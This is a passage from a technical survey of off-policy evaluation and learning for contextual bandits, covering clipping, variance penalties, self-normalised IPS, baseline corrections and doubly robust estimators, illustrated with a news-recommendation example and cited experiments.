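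The researchers widened the usable range without new data by replacing the density of the exact multiplier with the total probability of all multipliers that would have produced the same ads. This works because a user sees the ads but not the reserve, so every multiplier that produces the same page leads to the same clicks. For example, if a set of ads has a probability of 22% under the original distribution and 34% under the new one, its weight is 34/22, or about 1.5. The change made the inner intervals for ads and clicks much narrower. Revenue also depends on the prices of the clicked ads, so its weights must account for those prices.

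### An interval without a threshold

*Empirical Likelihood for Contextual Bandits* (Karampatziakis, Langford and Mineiro, 2019) gives a confidence interval that doesn't require choosing a clipping threshold. The interval contains the policy value of every distribution of weights and rewards that has an average weight of 1 and under which the log is not too improbable. Such a distribution may include one weight that is missing from the log, either the largest or the smallest possible.

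Suppose a log of 100 visits has 91 records of A, 9 of B and none of C, and the engineers know that the largest possible weight is 50. Under the most likely distribution, a weight of 50 then has a probability of 0.97%, close to C's true share of 1%. The log contains no information about the reward that goes with this weight, so with typical click rates for A and B, the estimated value of the target policy can be anywhere from 0.08 to 0.57. Setting the unknown reward to one half, as Karampatziakis and colleagues do in their synthetic tests, gives about 0.33, compared with a true value of 0.28.

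They also computed 2,400 intervals on 40 classification data sets converted into bandit problems. Their 95% intervals contained the true value 97.5% of the time, compared with 91.2% for normal-approximation intervals of about the same width. Intervals based on the binomial distribution contained it 99.6% of the time but were typically almost three times as wide. The method has no threshold to tune, but it assumes positivity, and the engineers must supply the largest possible weight.

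### Learning from the lower limit

Intervals can also guide the choice of a policy. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* recommends picking the policy with the highest lower limit, because the policy with the highest plain estimate may be one that the log hardly covers. This is called pessimism. With a cap of 10 and unlimited data, the mixture of 90% B and 10% C has the highest capped estimate. Its interval is [0.22, 0.22], because no weight exceeds the cap. The interval for "Always show C" is [0.04, 0.94], so the pessimistic choice is the mixture.

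A short proof supports pessimism. Let L(π) be a lower bound on the value of policy π, π̂ the policy with the highest lower bound, and π* the best policy.

1. V(π̂) ≥ L(π̂), if the limit is valid.
2. L(π̂) ≥ L(π*), because π̂ has the highest limit.
3. The chosen policy therefore falls short of the best one by at most V(π*) − L(π*).

The shortfall depends only on how well the log covers the best policy. A bad policy with poor coverage does no harm, whereas under plain IPS it could easily get the highest estimate and be chosen. The lower limits must hold for all policies at once, because a search tends to select policies whose limits happen to be too high.

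In *Policy Learning "without" Overlap* (2025), Jin, Ren, Yang and Wang use this reasoning to drop the usual assumption that every action's propensity is above some common minimum. Their algorithm maximises a lower confidence limit. Its guarantee depends on the complexity of the policy class and on the overlap for the best policy, so it is weak if the log barely covers that policy.

Swaminathan and Joachims build pessimism into training with a penalty for variance. In terms of rewards, their method maximises

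V̂_M(π) − λ √(s²(π)/n),

where V̂_M is the capped IPS estimate, s² is the sample variance of the capped, weighted rewards, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The square root is the estimate's standard error, so a policy that relies on a few heavily weighted records scores lower than one with the same estimate and better coverage.

They tested the penalty on four data sets in which a policy assigns several labels to each item and learns only how many were wrong. The weights were capped both with and without the penalty, so the comparison isolates the penalty's effect. With one training method, the penalty lowered the average number of wrong labels from 2.81 to 2.20 on one data set, but only from 0.921 to 0.918 on another. The improvement was statistically significant on all four.

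Losses still need to be on the right scale when using the variance penalty. If losses are zero or more, a policy that avoids every logged action has zero estimated loss and zero variance, so Swaminathan and Joachims rescale losses to lie between −1 and 0.

Karampatziakis and colleagues instead train policies by maximising the lower end of their interval. They compared this method with a strong existing system on 40 data sets, using seven ways of choosing the logged actions. Their method did significantly better in 99 of the 280 comparisons and significantly worse in 28, with no clear difference in the rest. Under one of the seven logging methods, it did significantly worse on ten data sets and significantly better on four.

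### Clipping bias and thresholds that depend on the policy

*Fast Best-in-Class Regret for Contextual Bandits* studies a system that updates its policy after every decision and so creates its own log. The method combines a capped estimate with a variance penalty. The analysis assumes that as a policy's performance approaches the best policy's, the variance of the weights needed to evaluate the best policy shrinks at a rate set by a number β between 0 and 1.

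Because the bias of capping is at most proportional to this variance, the cap can grow more slowly when β is large. For simple policy classes, the cap after t decisions is about t^((1−β)/(2−β)). This is close to √t when β is near 0, t^(1/3) when β is one half, and logarithmic in t when β is 1. The square-root rule therefore roughly matches the theory when the variance falls very little as the policy improves.

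For richer policy classes, learning is slower without a minimum propensity. In one case, with β equal to one half, the total shortfall after T decisions grows like T^0.50 instead of T^0.43. The theorem does not assume a minimum propensity, but its variance condition requires every policy in the class to give some probability to each action the best policy takes. The theorem therefore still assumes positivity for the best policy, as Jin and colleagues do.

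*Offline Policy Learning with Weight Clipping and Heaviside Composite Optimization* chooses the threshold and the policy together. Each policy has its own best threshold, so a direct search would solve one optimisation problem inside another. The researchers show that the estimated error can change only when the threshold M passes one of the values of 1/π0(g(x_i)|x_i) in the log. The best threshold is therefore one of a finite list, and they derive an explicit formula for it. They substitute this formula into the policy search and solve the resulting problem by integer programming.

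In simulations with 400 to 1,000 records, policies learned with the new method came closer to the best policy than those learned with IPS or the doubly robust estimator. The exact design is unclear, because the three treatment probabilities in the paper, 0.9, 0.185 and 0.015, add up to 1.1. The researchers also used data from a randomised trial of 4,715 farming households to decide which ones an insurer should invite to an information session. The estimated profit per household was 46.71 yuan with the new method, 46.12 with the doubly robust estimator and 38.87 with IPS. The gain over the doubly robust estimator is small, and few propensities are likely to be tiny in a two-armed trial, so the trial data are a weak test of clipping.

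This method clips but does not maximise a lower bound on a policy's value. Where it drops a correction, it relies on the reward model, which may be too optimistic. Its guarantee therefore depends on the largest estimation error of any policy in the class, while the guarantee of Jin and colleagues depends on the estimation error of the best policy.

### When the best action is rare in the log

The main objection to pessimism is that it can reject a good action just because the log has few records of it. Suppose a log of 100 visits has nine clicks from 90 records of A, two clicks from nine records of B, and one click from a single record of C. With no cap and λ = 2, the penalised scores are as follows:

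| Policy | Estimate | Standard error | Penalised score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logging policy | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.112 |
| Always show B | 0.22 | 0.16 | −0.09 | 0.20 |
| Target policy | 0.59 | 0.50 | −0.42 | 0.28 |
| Always show C | 1.00 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.40 |

The penalty ranks the policies in the reverse of their true order. The caution is reasonable, since a single click is poor evidence for C and the same log could easily have come from a site where C was the worst article. But the simulation in *Offline Policy Learning with Weight Clipping and Heaviside Composite Optimization* cannot show this kind of misranking, because its rarely logged treatments were always the worse ones.

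If the penalty is the only source of pessimism, more data can correct the mistake, because the standard errors shrink as the log grows. From about 2,300 visits onward, "always show C" typically scores higher than "always show B". With a fixed cap of 10, this never happens. More data also doesn't help if the logging policy never shows C. In one experiment, Swaminathan and Joachims made the logging policy more and more deterministic, until the learned policy did no better than always taking the logging policy's preferred action.

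The mistake can also perpetuate itself, because if the site adopts the cautious policy and uses it to collect the next log, that log may contain even fewer records of C. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* suggests using the upper limit to prevent this. "Always show C" has a lower limit of 0.04 but an upper limit of 0.94, so it is worth exploring in the next round of data collection. The paper recommends deploying the policy with the best lower limit while maintaining a minimum level of exploration.

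## Self-normalised estimators and baseline corrections

Clipping makes an estimate less variable by shrinking the largest weights. Self-normalisation leaves the weights alone and changes the denominator. IPS divides the weighted sum of rewards by the number of records, while self-normalised IPS (SNIPS) divides it by the sum of the weights:

V̂_SN(π) = Σ_i w_i r_i / Σ_i w_i.

Under positivity the weights average 1 in a long log, so the two denominators are nearly equal. In a short log they can differ a lot. Suppose 100 visits to the news page include two records of C, both clicked. C has appeared twice as often as expected, and the weights add up to about 150. IPS estimates a click rate of 1.08, and SNIPS divides this by the average weight, 1.5, to get 0.72.

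Survey statisticians call this the Hájek estimator. Khan and Ugander (2021), in *Adaptive normalization for IPW estimation*, illustrate it with ten units that all have the value 1. Nine of them each have a 50% chance of entering the sample, and the tenth has a 1 in 100,000 chance. If four of the nine enter, the IPS estimate of the mean is 0.8. If the tenth enters too, the estimate is about 10,000. The Hájek estimate is 1 in both cases.

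### Variance and bias

The large-sample variance of SNIPS follows in three steps, where W̄ is the average weight in the log:

1. V̂_SN − V(π) = [ (1/n) Σ_i w_i (r_i − V(π)) ] / W̄. This only rewrites the definition.
2. Under positivity W̄ tends to 1, so in a long log the error is close to the average of w(r − V(π)).
3. That average has expectation zero, so its variance is **(1/n) · E[w² (r − V(π))²]**.

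The variance of IPS per record is the mean of w²r² minus a constant, so it depends on how far rewards lie from zero. The variance of SNIPS depends instead on how far rewards lie from the policy's value. In the news example, switching from IPS to SNIPS reduces the variance per record from 10.13 to 6.53. To match the precision of a live test, SNIPS needs about 32 times as many records as the test, compared with about 50 times for IPS.

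SNIPS is biased because it divides by a random quantity. Replacing 1/W̄ with its approximation 1 − (W̄ − 1) in step 1 and taking the expectation gives

E[V̂_SN] − V(π) ≈ −(1/n) · E[w² (r − V(π))].

In the example, the bias is −2.9/n, or about −0.03 with 100 visits and −0.003 with 1,000. The standard error shrinks more slowly, as 1/√n, so the bias soon becomes negligible by comparison. The typical errors compared in the table include the bias.

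| Visits in the log | IPS | SNIPS | Cap at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.318 | 0.21 | 0.177 |
| 1,000 | 0.101 | 0.08 | 0.162 |
| 10,000 | 0.032 | 0.026 | 0.160 |

The cap is better in the shortest log, and SNIPS is better in the longer ones.

The gain can be much larger when the weights are extreme. *Adaptive Doubly Robust Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Diverse User Behavior* (2026) reports tests of self-normalising an estimator for rankings. In one test condition, this raised the squared bias from 1.0 to 4.0 but cut the variance from 314 to 6.5. In another, where the variance started at only 0.31, it cut the mean squared error by a tenth.

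Self-normalisation can also increase the variance. If nobody ever clicked on C, the target policy would be worth 0.08. Records of C would add nothing to the IPS sum, however large their weights, and the variance of IPS would be 0.20 per record. In SNIPS they would still enlarge the denominator and lower the estimate, and the variance would be 0.34.

### Range and shifts

SNIPS is a weighted average of the logged rewards, so it always lies between the lowest and highest reward in the log. Unlike IPS, it can never estimate a click rate above 100%.

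Adding a constant c to every reward adds exactly c to the SNIPS estimate, because Σ w_i (r_i + c) / Σ w_i = V̂_SN + c. IPS does not have this property, because the average weight is rarely exactly 1 in a finite log. How rewards are coded therefore affects the precision of IPS even when positivity holds. If the engineers record no click as −1 and a click as 0, the variance of IPS rises from 10.13 to 15.32 per record, while that of SNIPS stays at 6.53.

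### Propensity overfitting

These two properties matter most in learning, where a search over policies can exploit any quirk of the estimator. Swaminathan and Joachims (2015), in *The Self-Normalized Estimator for Counterfactual Learning*, show that a flexible learner can improve its IPS score without finding better actions. It can do this by moving probability onto the logged actions when rewards are positive, or away from them when rewards are negative. This problem, which they call propensity overfitting, happens even when the logging policy gives every action a substantial probability.

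Their example has 100 kinds of visitor and 100 articles. Each kind of visitor has one right article, which earns a reward of 2, and every other article earns 1. The logging policy picks articles uniformly at random, so a record has a weight of 100 if the new policy would have picked the same article and 0 otherwise. The log has 1,000 visits, about ten from each kind of visitor. The table shows three policies a learner might consider, with the original rewards and with 2 subtracted from each reward.

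| What the policy shows each kind of visitor | True value | IPS | SNIPS | IPS, rewards minus 2 | SNIPS, rewards minus 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The right article | 2 | about 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| A wrong article that is in the log for that kind | 1 | 10 or more | 1 | −10 or less | −1 |
| A wrong article that is not in the log for that kind | 1 | 0 | undefined | 0 | undefined |

With the original rewards, IPS gives the highest score to the policy that copies wrong articles from the log. That policy matches at least one record for every kind of visitor, about ten times as many records as an average policy. Its weights therefore average 10 or more instead of 1, which inflates its score. After the subtraction, the copying policy scores very poorly, but a policy that avoids every logged article ties with the best policy. In supervised learning, by contrast, adding a constant to every loss does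 not change which model has the lowest average loss.

SNIPS removes the advantage a policy can get from a large or small average weight, but it does not prevent ordinary overfitting. The log contains the right article for only about ten of the 100 kinds of visitor. A policy that shows those ten the right article, and shows the other 90 kinds wrong articles that the log never pairs with them, also gets a SNIPS score of 2, although its true value is only 1.1. The score still cannot exceed the highest reward. SNIPS is undefined for a policy that matches no record in the log, so a learning program needs a rule for that case.

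### The Norm-POEM experiments

Swaminathan and Joachims had earlier built a learner, called POEM, that combines capped IPS with a penalty for variance. In Norm-POEM they replaced the IPS estimate with SNIPS and used the matching variance estimate,

Σ_i w_i² (r_i − V̂_SN)² / (Σ_i w_i)².

They kept the cap on the weights, because without it the variance of SNIPS can be infinite too.

They tested both learners on the four multi-label data sets they had used for POEM. The logging policy, a classifier trained on 5% of the labelled data, labelled each training item four times. The table gives the number of wrong labels per test item, averaged over ten runs. The last row is for a classifier trained on all the correct labels.

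| Policy | Scene (6 labels) | Yeast (14) | TMC (22) | LYRL (4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logging policy | 1.511 | 5.577 | 3.442 | 1.459 |
| POEM | 1.200 | 4.520 | 2.152 | 0.914 |
| SNIPS without the variance penalty | 1.072 | 3.905 | 3.609 | 0.806 |
| Norm-POEM | 1.045 | 3.876 | 2.072 | 0.799 |
| Classifier with full labels | 0.657 | 2.830 | 1.187 | 0.222 |

Norm-POEM was significantly better than POEM on all four datasets. The variance penalty was still useful with self-normalisation, since SNIPS without the penalty learned a policy on TMC that was slightly worse than the logging policy.

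Swaminathan and Joachims tested whether propensity overfitting was the cause by checking the average weight of each learned policy. POEM normally uses losses rescaled to be negative, and on TMC its policy had an average weight of 2.8. When they made the losses positive, the average weight fell to 0.000, so the policy avoided almost everything in the log. It got 17.3 of the 22 labels wrong, where random guessing would get 11 wrong. Norm-POEM had an average weight of 0.94 and got about 2.1 labels wrong with either coding. This is good evidence that propensity overfitting was the cause, because only the coding of the losses changed. With the negative coding that POEM was designed for, Norm-POEM's gain over POEM on TMC was only 4%.

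### When the log misses part of the policy

The justification for SNIPS relies on the weights averaging 1 in the long run. *Kernel weighted importance sampling for off-policy evaluation in contextual bandits* notes that the bias of SNIPS disappears with more data only if positivity holds and the propensity model is correct. In the earlier example where the site never shows C, the weighted rewards average 0.08 and the weights average 0.5, so SNIPS converges to 0.08/0.5 = 0.16 instead of the true value of 0.28.

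The 0.16 is the click rate among the visitors to whom the target policy would show A or B. Using SNIPS amounts to assuming that C would have the same click rate, whereas IPS gives C a reward of zero. The SNIPS assumption is often more natural and does not depend on how the engineers code the rewards, but it is still a guess, since the log is consistent with any value from 0.08 to 0.58. Dividing by the sum of the weights also hides the lack of data on C, because the normalised weights always average 1. An analyst who uses SNIPS should therefore also report the average weight before normalisation.

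Because of the same assumption, a learner can raise its SNIPS estimate while lowering the policy's true value. If the target policy moves all of A's probability to C, it shows B to 30% of visitors and C to 70%. The estimate rises from 0.16 to 0.20, because B is now the only action in the policy that the log covers. If nobody would click on C, the true value falls from 0.08 to 0.06. Even a policy that shows B to 1% of visitors and C to the rest gets an estimate of 0.20.

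*Multi-Objective Recommendation via Multivariate Policy Learning* (Jeunen, Mandav and colleagues, 2024) describes this problem for continuous actions. The system it studies ranks short videos by a weighted sum of predicted likes, shares and other signals, and an action sets the weights. A natural way to collect data is to draw each weight uniformly from a range around its current value. The policy under evaluation, however, draws weights from a normal distribution centred on the proposed values, and part of that distribution lies outside the range. If the distribution is narrow and centred on an edge of the range, half of its probability is outside. With five weights and a narrow distribution centred on a corner, 31/32 of the probability is outside.

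Jeunen and colleagues warn that a learner can raise its SNIPS estimate by moving its policy to the edge of the log's support or beyond, which shrinks the denominator. The numerator shrinks too, so the estimate rises only if the records that still carry weight have higher rewards than those left behind, as B's do in the news example. Few records carry weight at the edge, so a handful with high rewards by chance may be enough to raise the estimate. Jeunen and colleagues recommend against both self-normalisation and shifting the rewards when the log lacks support.

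### Banner ads at Criteo

A finite log can miss some of the actions a policy would choose, even when the logging policy covers them all. *Large-scale Validation of Counterfactual Learning Methods* (Lefortier, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2016) describes an example, a public log of 103 million ad impressions released by researchers at the advertising company Criteo and several universities. Each banner has between one and six slots for products. The system scored the candidate products and filled the slots one after another at random, with probabilities proportional to the scores. Every possible banner had some chance of appearing, but a banner's propensity is a product over its slots and can be tiny. The average inverse propensity was 12 for banners with one slot and 3.5 billion for banners with six.

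The table gives estimated clicks per 10,000 impressions for a policy that fills the slots uniformly at random, with 99% intervals for IPS. The average weight should be 1 in every row.

| Slots | Average weight | IPS | SNIPS | Logging policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 48 ± 6 | 49 | 54 |
| 2 | 0.93 | 40 ± 11 | 42 | 53 |
| 3 | 0.86 | 62 ± 59 | 73 | 64 |
| 4 | 0.88 | 90 ± 13 | 103 | 141 |
| 5 | 0.37 | 59 ± 49 | 157 | 126 |
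| 6 | 0.51 | 48 ± 21 | 95 | 91 |

For one or two slots, IPS and SNIPS nearly agree. For five slots, the IPS estimate of the random policy's click rate is less than half the logging policy's rate, while the SNIPS estimate is a quarter above it. SNIPS is probably far too high, since it would be surprising if random products beat products chosen for the user. IPS may well be too low, since the log is missing 63% of the expected weight. Nobody ran the random policy live, so its true click rate is unknown.

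Lefortier and colleagues conclude that SNIPS often balances bias and variance better but can "fail catastrophically" when the variance is very high. They advise against relying on either estimate alone. The confidence intervals do not guard against this failure. For five slots, the interval for the average weight runs from 0.26 to 0.49, which excludes the true mean of 1.

The comparison of learning methods covered only banners with one slot. The logging policy received 53.5 clicks per 10,000 impressions on the test data. A policy that showed the product with the highest predicted click rate received an estimated 48.4, and POEM received 58.0 ± 3.4. All the learned policies had average weights between 1.00 and 1.01, so IPS and SNIPS gave almost the same results. POEM's gain is therefore unlikely to come from differences in the average weight.

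### Subtracting a baseline

Another way to use the average weight is to subtract a constant β, called a baseline, from every reward before weighting and to add it back afterwards:

V̂_β(π) = β + (1/n) Σ_i w_i (r_i − β).

Under positivity, this estimator is unbiased for any β fixed in advance, because the weights average 1 in expectation and the two βs cancel. It is the doubly robust estimator whose reward model always predicts β. If positivity fails, the estimator uses β as the reward for missing actions. If C is never shown, the estimate tends to 0.08 + 0.5β.

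The variance per record is a quadratic function of β,

Var(w r) − 2β Cov(w, w r) + β² Var(w),

and it is lowest at

β* = Cov(w, w r) / Var(w) = E[(w² − w) r] / E[w² − w].

Gupta, Jeunen and colleagues (2024) derive this formula in *Optimal Baseline Corrections for Off-Policy Contextual Bandits*. In the news example, β* is about 0.40. It is a weighted average of the three click rates, with relative weights of −0.16 for A, 0.70 for B and 24.5 for C, so it is almost exactly C's click rate. C has the largest weight because nearly all of the variance comes from it.

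Jeunen and Gupta (2026), in *Additive Control Variates Dominate Self-Normalisation in Off-Policy Evaluation*, show how SNIPS fits into this picture. Their proof compares it with the estimator whose baseline is the policy's true value, V(π):

V̂_SN − V̂_β=V(π) = [ (1/n) Σ_i w_i (r_i − V(π)) ] · (1 − W̄)/W̄.

Both factors on the right shrink like 1/√n, so their product shrinks like 1/n, faster than the error of either estimator. In a long log, SNIPS therefore behaves like IPS with V(π) as its baseline. This is a reasonable baseline but not usually the best one. The variance of SNIPS exceeds the minimum by

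(1/n) · (V(π) Var(w) − Cov(w, w r))² / Var(w),

which is zero only if β* equals V(π).

| Estimator | Baseline | Variance per record |
|---|---|---|
| IPS | 0 | 10.13 |
| SNIPS | 0.28, in effect | 6.53 |
| Best baseline | 0.40 | 6.19 |
| A poor baseline | 1 | 15.32 |

Most of the improvement here comes from using any sensible baseline. The optimal baseline, β*, gives a variance only 5% lower than that of SNIPS. The difference would be larger if the heavily weighted actions had rewards far from the policy's average. For example, if nobody clicked on C, β* would be about 0.005 and plain IPS would be close to optimal.

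The theorem assumes independent records, bounded rewards, and bounded weights with a mean of 1. It therefore requires positivity and does not cover the heavy-tailed weights that Ma and Wang studied. It also compares SNIPS with the best baseline, which engineers have to estimate. Using the same log to estimate both the baseline and the policy's value introduces a bias of order 1/n, as in SNIPS. To avoid this, Jeunen and Gupta suggest estimating the baseline on one part of the log and the policy's value on the rest, then rotating the parts and averaging the results.

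They still regard SNIPS as a stable and convenient default for very small logs, and note that the choice hardly matters when the two policies are similar. The news example supports using SNIPS for small logs. With 100 visits, its typical error is 0.21, compared with 0.25 for the estimator with a baseline fixed at 0.40. The baseline estimator can also give estimates outside the range of the rewards. If the log has two records of C and no clicks on either, it gives a click rate of about −0.12, while SNIPS gives 0.05. At 1,000 visits, both have a typical error of about 0.08.

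Khan and Ugander reached the same estimator from a different starting point. They studied a family that Trotter and Tukey proposed in the 1950s, which divides the weighted sum by a mixture of the two denominators:

V̂_λ = Σ_i w_i r_i / ( (1 − λ) n + λ Σ_i w_i ).

IPS has λ = 0 and SNIPS has λ = 1, but the best λ can lie outside this range. In a long log, the best λ is β*/V(π), which is 1.42 in the news example. Because V(π) is unknown, Khan and Ugander start with the IPS estimate, compute λ from it, use that λ to update the estimate, and repeat. The estimates converge to the baseline estimator with an estimated β*. Khan and Ugander call this adaptive normalisation and prove that its large-sample variance is never higher than that of IPS or SNIPS. The proof assumes bounded outcomes and propensities that stay a fixed distance away from 0 and 1. If outcomes are unrelated to the propensities,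 SNIPS is already optimal.

Gupta and colleagues tested the baseline estimator on logs from the fashion retailer ZOZOTOWN. The average relative error was 12.8% for IPS, 11.4% for the doubly robust estimator, 11.1% for SNIPS and 10.8% for the estimator with the best baseline. The last three had standard deviations of almost 4 percentage points, so this test does not show which of them is most accurate. In simulations with 100 to a million records, the estimator with the best baseline was about as accurate as SNIPS when the logging policy was fairly random, and clearly more accurate when the policy strongly favoured good or bad actions.

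### Baselines in training

Baselines are easier than SNIPS to use when training a policy. Large models learn from small batches of records, which works when the objective is a sum with one term per record. SNIPS is a ratio of two sums, so averaging its gradients over small batches does not give the gradient for the whole log. BanditNet avoids this problem by subtracting a constant λ from every reward and then maximising IPS. If the policy with the highest SNIPS score has an average weight of S, it also has the highest IPS score among all policies with that average weight. Finding it under that constraint is equivalent to maximising IPS with the right λ subtracted. Engineers don't know S or λ beforehand, so they try several values of λ and see which gives the best result.

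Gupta and colleagues point out that λ acts as a baseline, and they choose it by formula instead. The best baseline for training minimises the variance of the gradient, and it generally differs from the one that minimises the variance of the estimate. In their simulations, averaged over 32 runs, the gradient-optimal baseline gave less noisy gradients and better policies than BanditNet, and both beat plain IPS. When they trained on the whole log at once, SNIPS reached about the same quality as the gradient-optimal baseline but took longer.

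### Confidence limits for SNIPS

The usual confidence interval for SNIPS uses the variance estimate from Norm-POEM and assumes a normal distribution. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* warned that estimates may approach a normal distribution too slowly to justify such intervals. In a typical log of 100 visits where C appears once and receives no click, SNIPS gives about 0.09, with a 95% interval from −0.03 to 0.21, which misses the true value. About 22% of logs have exactly one record of C and no click on it.

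Jeunen and colleagues widen the interval when a few records account for most of the estimate. They replace the number of records n in the variance formula with 1 + n(e − 1)/e, where e is an effective sample size. Their best version of e is the sum of the weighted rewards divided by the largest weighted reward. In the log just described, e is 2.6, so the correction replaces n = 100 with about 63 and raises the upper limit from 0.21 to 0.28. In their simulations, it reduced the number of records needed for reliable 95% intervals by a factor of up to 60 on average. It cannot help if the log is missing actions that make up a large part of the policy's probability, because e depends only on the logged records.

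Kuzborskij, Vernade and colleagues (2020), in *Confident Off-Policy Evaluation and Selection through Self-Normalized Importance Weighting*, derive a lower limit that does not rely on a normal approximation or a cap on the weights. With probability at least 1 − 2e^(−x), for any x of at least 2,

V(π) ≥ B · (V̂_SN − ε) − √(x/(2n)),

where negative values count as zero. The margin ε grows when single records can carry a large share of the total weight. The factor B is at most 1 and allows for the bias of SNIPS. To compute both, the method keeps the logged contexts and repeatedly draws new actions from the logging policy. The simulated logs include rare actions that the real log may have missed by chance, so the limit takes account of C even if C is absent. This requires the logging policy's probabilities for all actions, and not only for the ones it took. If the logging policy never takes C,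 B tends to the covered share of the target policy, 0.5 in the news example, which would bring the limit down to 0.5 × 0.16 = 0.08 in a long log.

The published theorem is narrower than the original. The original proof assumed that a larger weight always goes with a larger weighted sum of rewards, which can fail because the choice of action determines both the weight and the reward. The published theorem applies only if each context has exactly one action with reward 1 and all others have reward 0, as in classification. Clicks on news articles do not meet this condition, since a visitor might click on several articles or on none. Kuzborskij and colleagues leave the general case open.

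The SNIPS lower limit worked well in classification experiments. The researchers used each method to choose among three policies, one of them close to perfect, ten times per data set. On eight real data sets, choosing by the SNIPS limit gave average rewards of 0.90 to 0.91, while choosing by the doubly robust estimate gave 0.21 to 0.91. A lower limit based on IPS with a constant added to the propensity did about as well as the SNIPS limit on five data sets, and gave 0.70 to 0.75 on the other three. The SNIPS limits were also very conservative. In a simulation with 10,000 records, all 100 of them were below the true value at every error rate tested.

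## Evaluating actions that the log does not cover

Clipping, variance penalties and self-normalisation all work with logged rewards. If the news site showed A to 90% of visitors, B to 10% and C to nobody, an analyst can only conclude from the log that the target policy's value is between 0.08 and 0.58. To narrow this range, the analyst has to assume something about C or evaluate a different policy.

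### Reward models

One option is to assume that a model can predict the missing rewards. The direct method (DM) fits a model q̂(x,a) to the logged rewards and averages its predictions over the actions that the target policy would take:

V̂_DM(π) = (1/n) Σ_i Σ_a π(a|x_i) q̂(x_i,a).

This estimate usually varies little from one log to the next, but any error in the model goes straight into it. The doubly robust (DR) estimator adds a correction from the logged rewards:

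V̂_DR(π) = V̂_DM(π) + (1/n) Σ_i w_i (r_i − q̂(x_i,a_i)).

The name refers to two kinds of protection. If the propensities are right, the estimate is unbiased even when the model is wrong, and if the model is right, errors in the propensities do no harm. The first protection depends on positivity. Suppose the propensities are exact and the engineers fitted the model on separate data:

1. The direct method's expectation is E_x [ Σ_a π(a|x) q̂(x,a) ], over all actions.
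2. The correction's expectation is E_x [ Σ π(a|x) (q(x,a) − q̂(x,a)) ], over supported actions only, because no others enter the log.
3. In the sum of the two, q̂ cancels on the supported actions and leaves the true reward q. **On the unsupported actions nothing cancels, and q̂ remains.**
4. The bias is therefore E_x [ Σ_{a: π0(a|x)=0} π(a|x) (q̂(x,a) − q(x,a)) ].

Sachdeva and colleagues split the estimator in the same way. Suppose the model is right about A and B but predicts a click rate of 0.25 for C. The DR estimate converges to 0.08 + 0.50 × 0.25 = 0.205, and more records of A and B will not correct it.

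London and Joachims, in *Offline Policy Evaluation with New Arms* (2020), derive the same bias for actions added after logging, such as new songs or films. Errors on the old actions affect DM but not DR, so their bound on the bias is smaller for DR. DR's actual bias can still be larger, because a model's errors sometimes offset each other in the DM estimate. For example, if a model predicts 0.28 for every article, DM gives 0.28, which happens to be the true value, while DR corrects the predictions for A and B and gives 0.22.

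Their paper also bounds the model's average error on the target policy's actions. Apart from terms that shrink as the log grows, the bound is the sum of three quantities:

- the model's average error on the logged rewards;
- the discrepancy, which compares how far apart two models' predictions are on the logging policy's actions and on the target policy's actions, and takes the largest difference over all pairs of models in the class;
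- the smallest total error, under both policies together, that any model in the class can achieve.

On the news page, a class of models with a separate click rate for each article has a discrepancy of 0.7 and a third term of zero. A class that predicts one rate for all articles has a discrepancy of zero and a third term of 0.19. The engineers can estimate the discrepancy without observing any clicks, since it involves only predictions. They cannot estimate the third term, because it depends on C's true click rate, so they still need an assumption about C to use the bound.

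London and Joachims suggest reweighting the training records to reduce the discrepancy. This requires knowing the target policy, which engineers often derive from the reward model that those records are used to train. London and Joachims therefore propose reweighting with a stand-in policy, such as one that picks uniformly from the new set of actions, and then keeping the final policy close to it. They did not test the idea.

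### Mixing weights and models

If C is rare but not absent, the engineers can use the logged rewards for some actions and the model for others. *CAB* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2018) compares several ways to do this. The SWITCH estimator uses IPS for actions with a weight of at most M and the model for all others. A small change in the policy can push an action's weight over M and make the estimate jump, so SWITCH is not suited to gradient-based training.

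Their own method, continuous adaptive blending (CAB), caps the weights and gives the model the part that the cap removes:

V̂_CAB(π) = (1/n) Σ_i [ min(w_i, M) r_i + Σ_a max(π(a|x_i) − M π0(a|x_i), 0) q̂(x_i,a) ].

The second term has the same form as the bias of a capped estimate, with the model's prediction in place of the true reward. CAB therefore has less bias than the cap alone if the model's predictions are closer to the true reward than zero is. Shrinkage methods keep the DR formula but reduce the large weights on its correction. CAB-DR, for example, caps those weights at M.

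The table uses M = 10 and the model that predicts 0.10, 0.20 and 0.25 for the three articles. The variances are calculated with the model held fixed.

| Estimator | Average, C shown to 1% | Variance per record, C shown to 1% | Average, C never shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPS | 0.28 | 10.13 | 0.08 |
| Cap at 10 | 0.12 | 0.59 | 0.08 |
| Direct method | 0.205 | 0 | 0.205 |
| Doubly robust | 0.28 | 6.72 | 0.205 |
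| SWITCH | 0.205 | 0.20 | 0.205 |
| CAB | 0.22 | 0.59 | 0.205 |
| CAB-DR | 0.22 | 0.43 | 0.205 |

With 100 visits and C shown to 1% of visitors, SWITCH and CAB-DR have a typical error of about 0.09, compared with 0.18 for the cap and 0.26 for DR. With 10,000 visits, DR is better than SWITCH and CAB-DR. But if the site never shows C, every method that uses a model gives 0.205, because they all rely entirely on the model when a propensity is zero.

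Su and colleagues tested the estimators on data from Amazon Music, using a live test to measure the true value. On average, only 33% of the available actions had a positive logging probability. The researchers estimated these probabilities by simulation, which can miss rare choices, so some of the other actions may have had small positive probabilities. CAB and SWITCH were more accurate than IPS and the direct method for most values of M, and more accurate than DR and CAB-DR over a wide range. The reward model came from the logging system, which had learned from its users, so it was probably better than one that engineers would fit from scratch.

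Hybrids can also fail to limit the weights enough. In *Marginal Density Ratio for Off-Policy Evaluation in Contextual Bandits*, Taufiq, Cornish and colleagues (2023) estimated propensities from 500 records of an image data set with 100 classes. The true value lay between 0 and 1, yet DR had a mean squared error of 3,824. A SWITCH version of DR reduced the error to 1.16 and a shrinkage version to 0.26, but the direct method alone had an error of 0.002.

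### Weighting by features or outcomes

A model needs some basis for its prediction about action C. *Offline Contextual Bandits in the Presence of New Actions* (Kishimoto, Muroi and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes actions that the logging policy never takes in some contexts from new actions, which it never takes in any context. If the policy takes an action in other contexts, the model can learn from those. For a new action, the model can use only the action's features, such as an article's topic.

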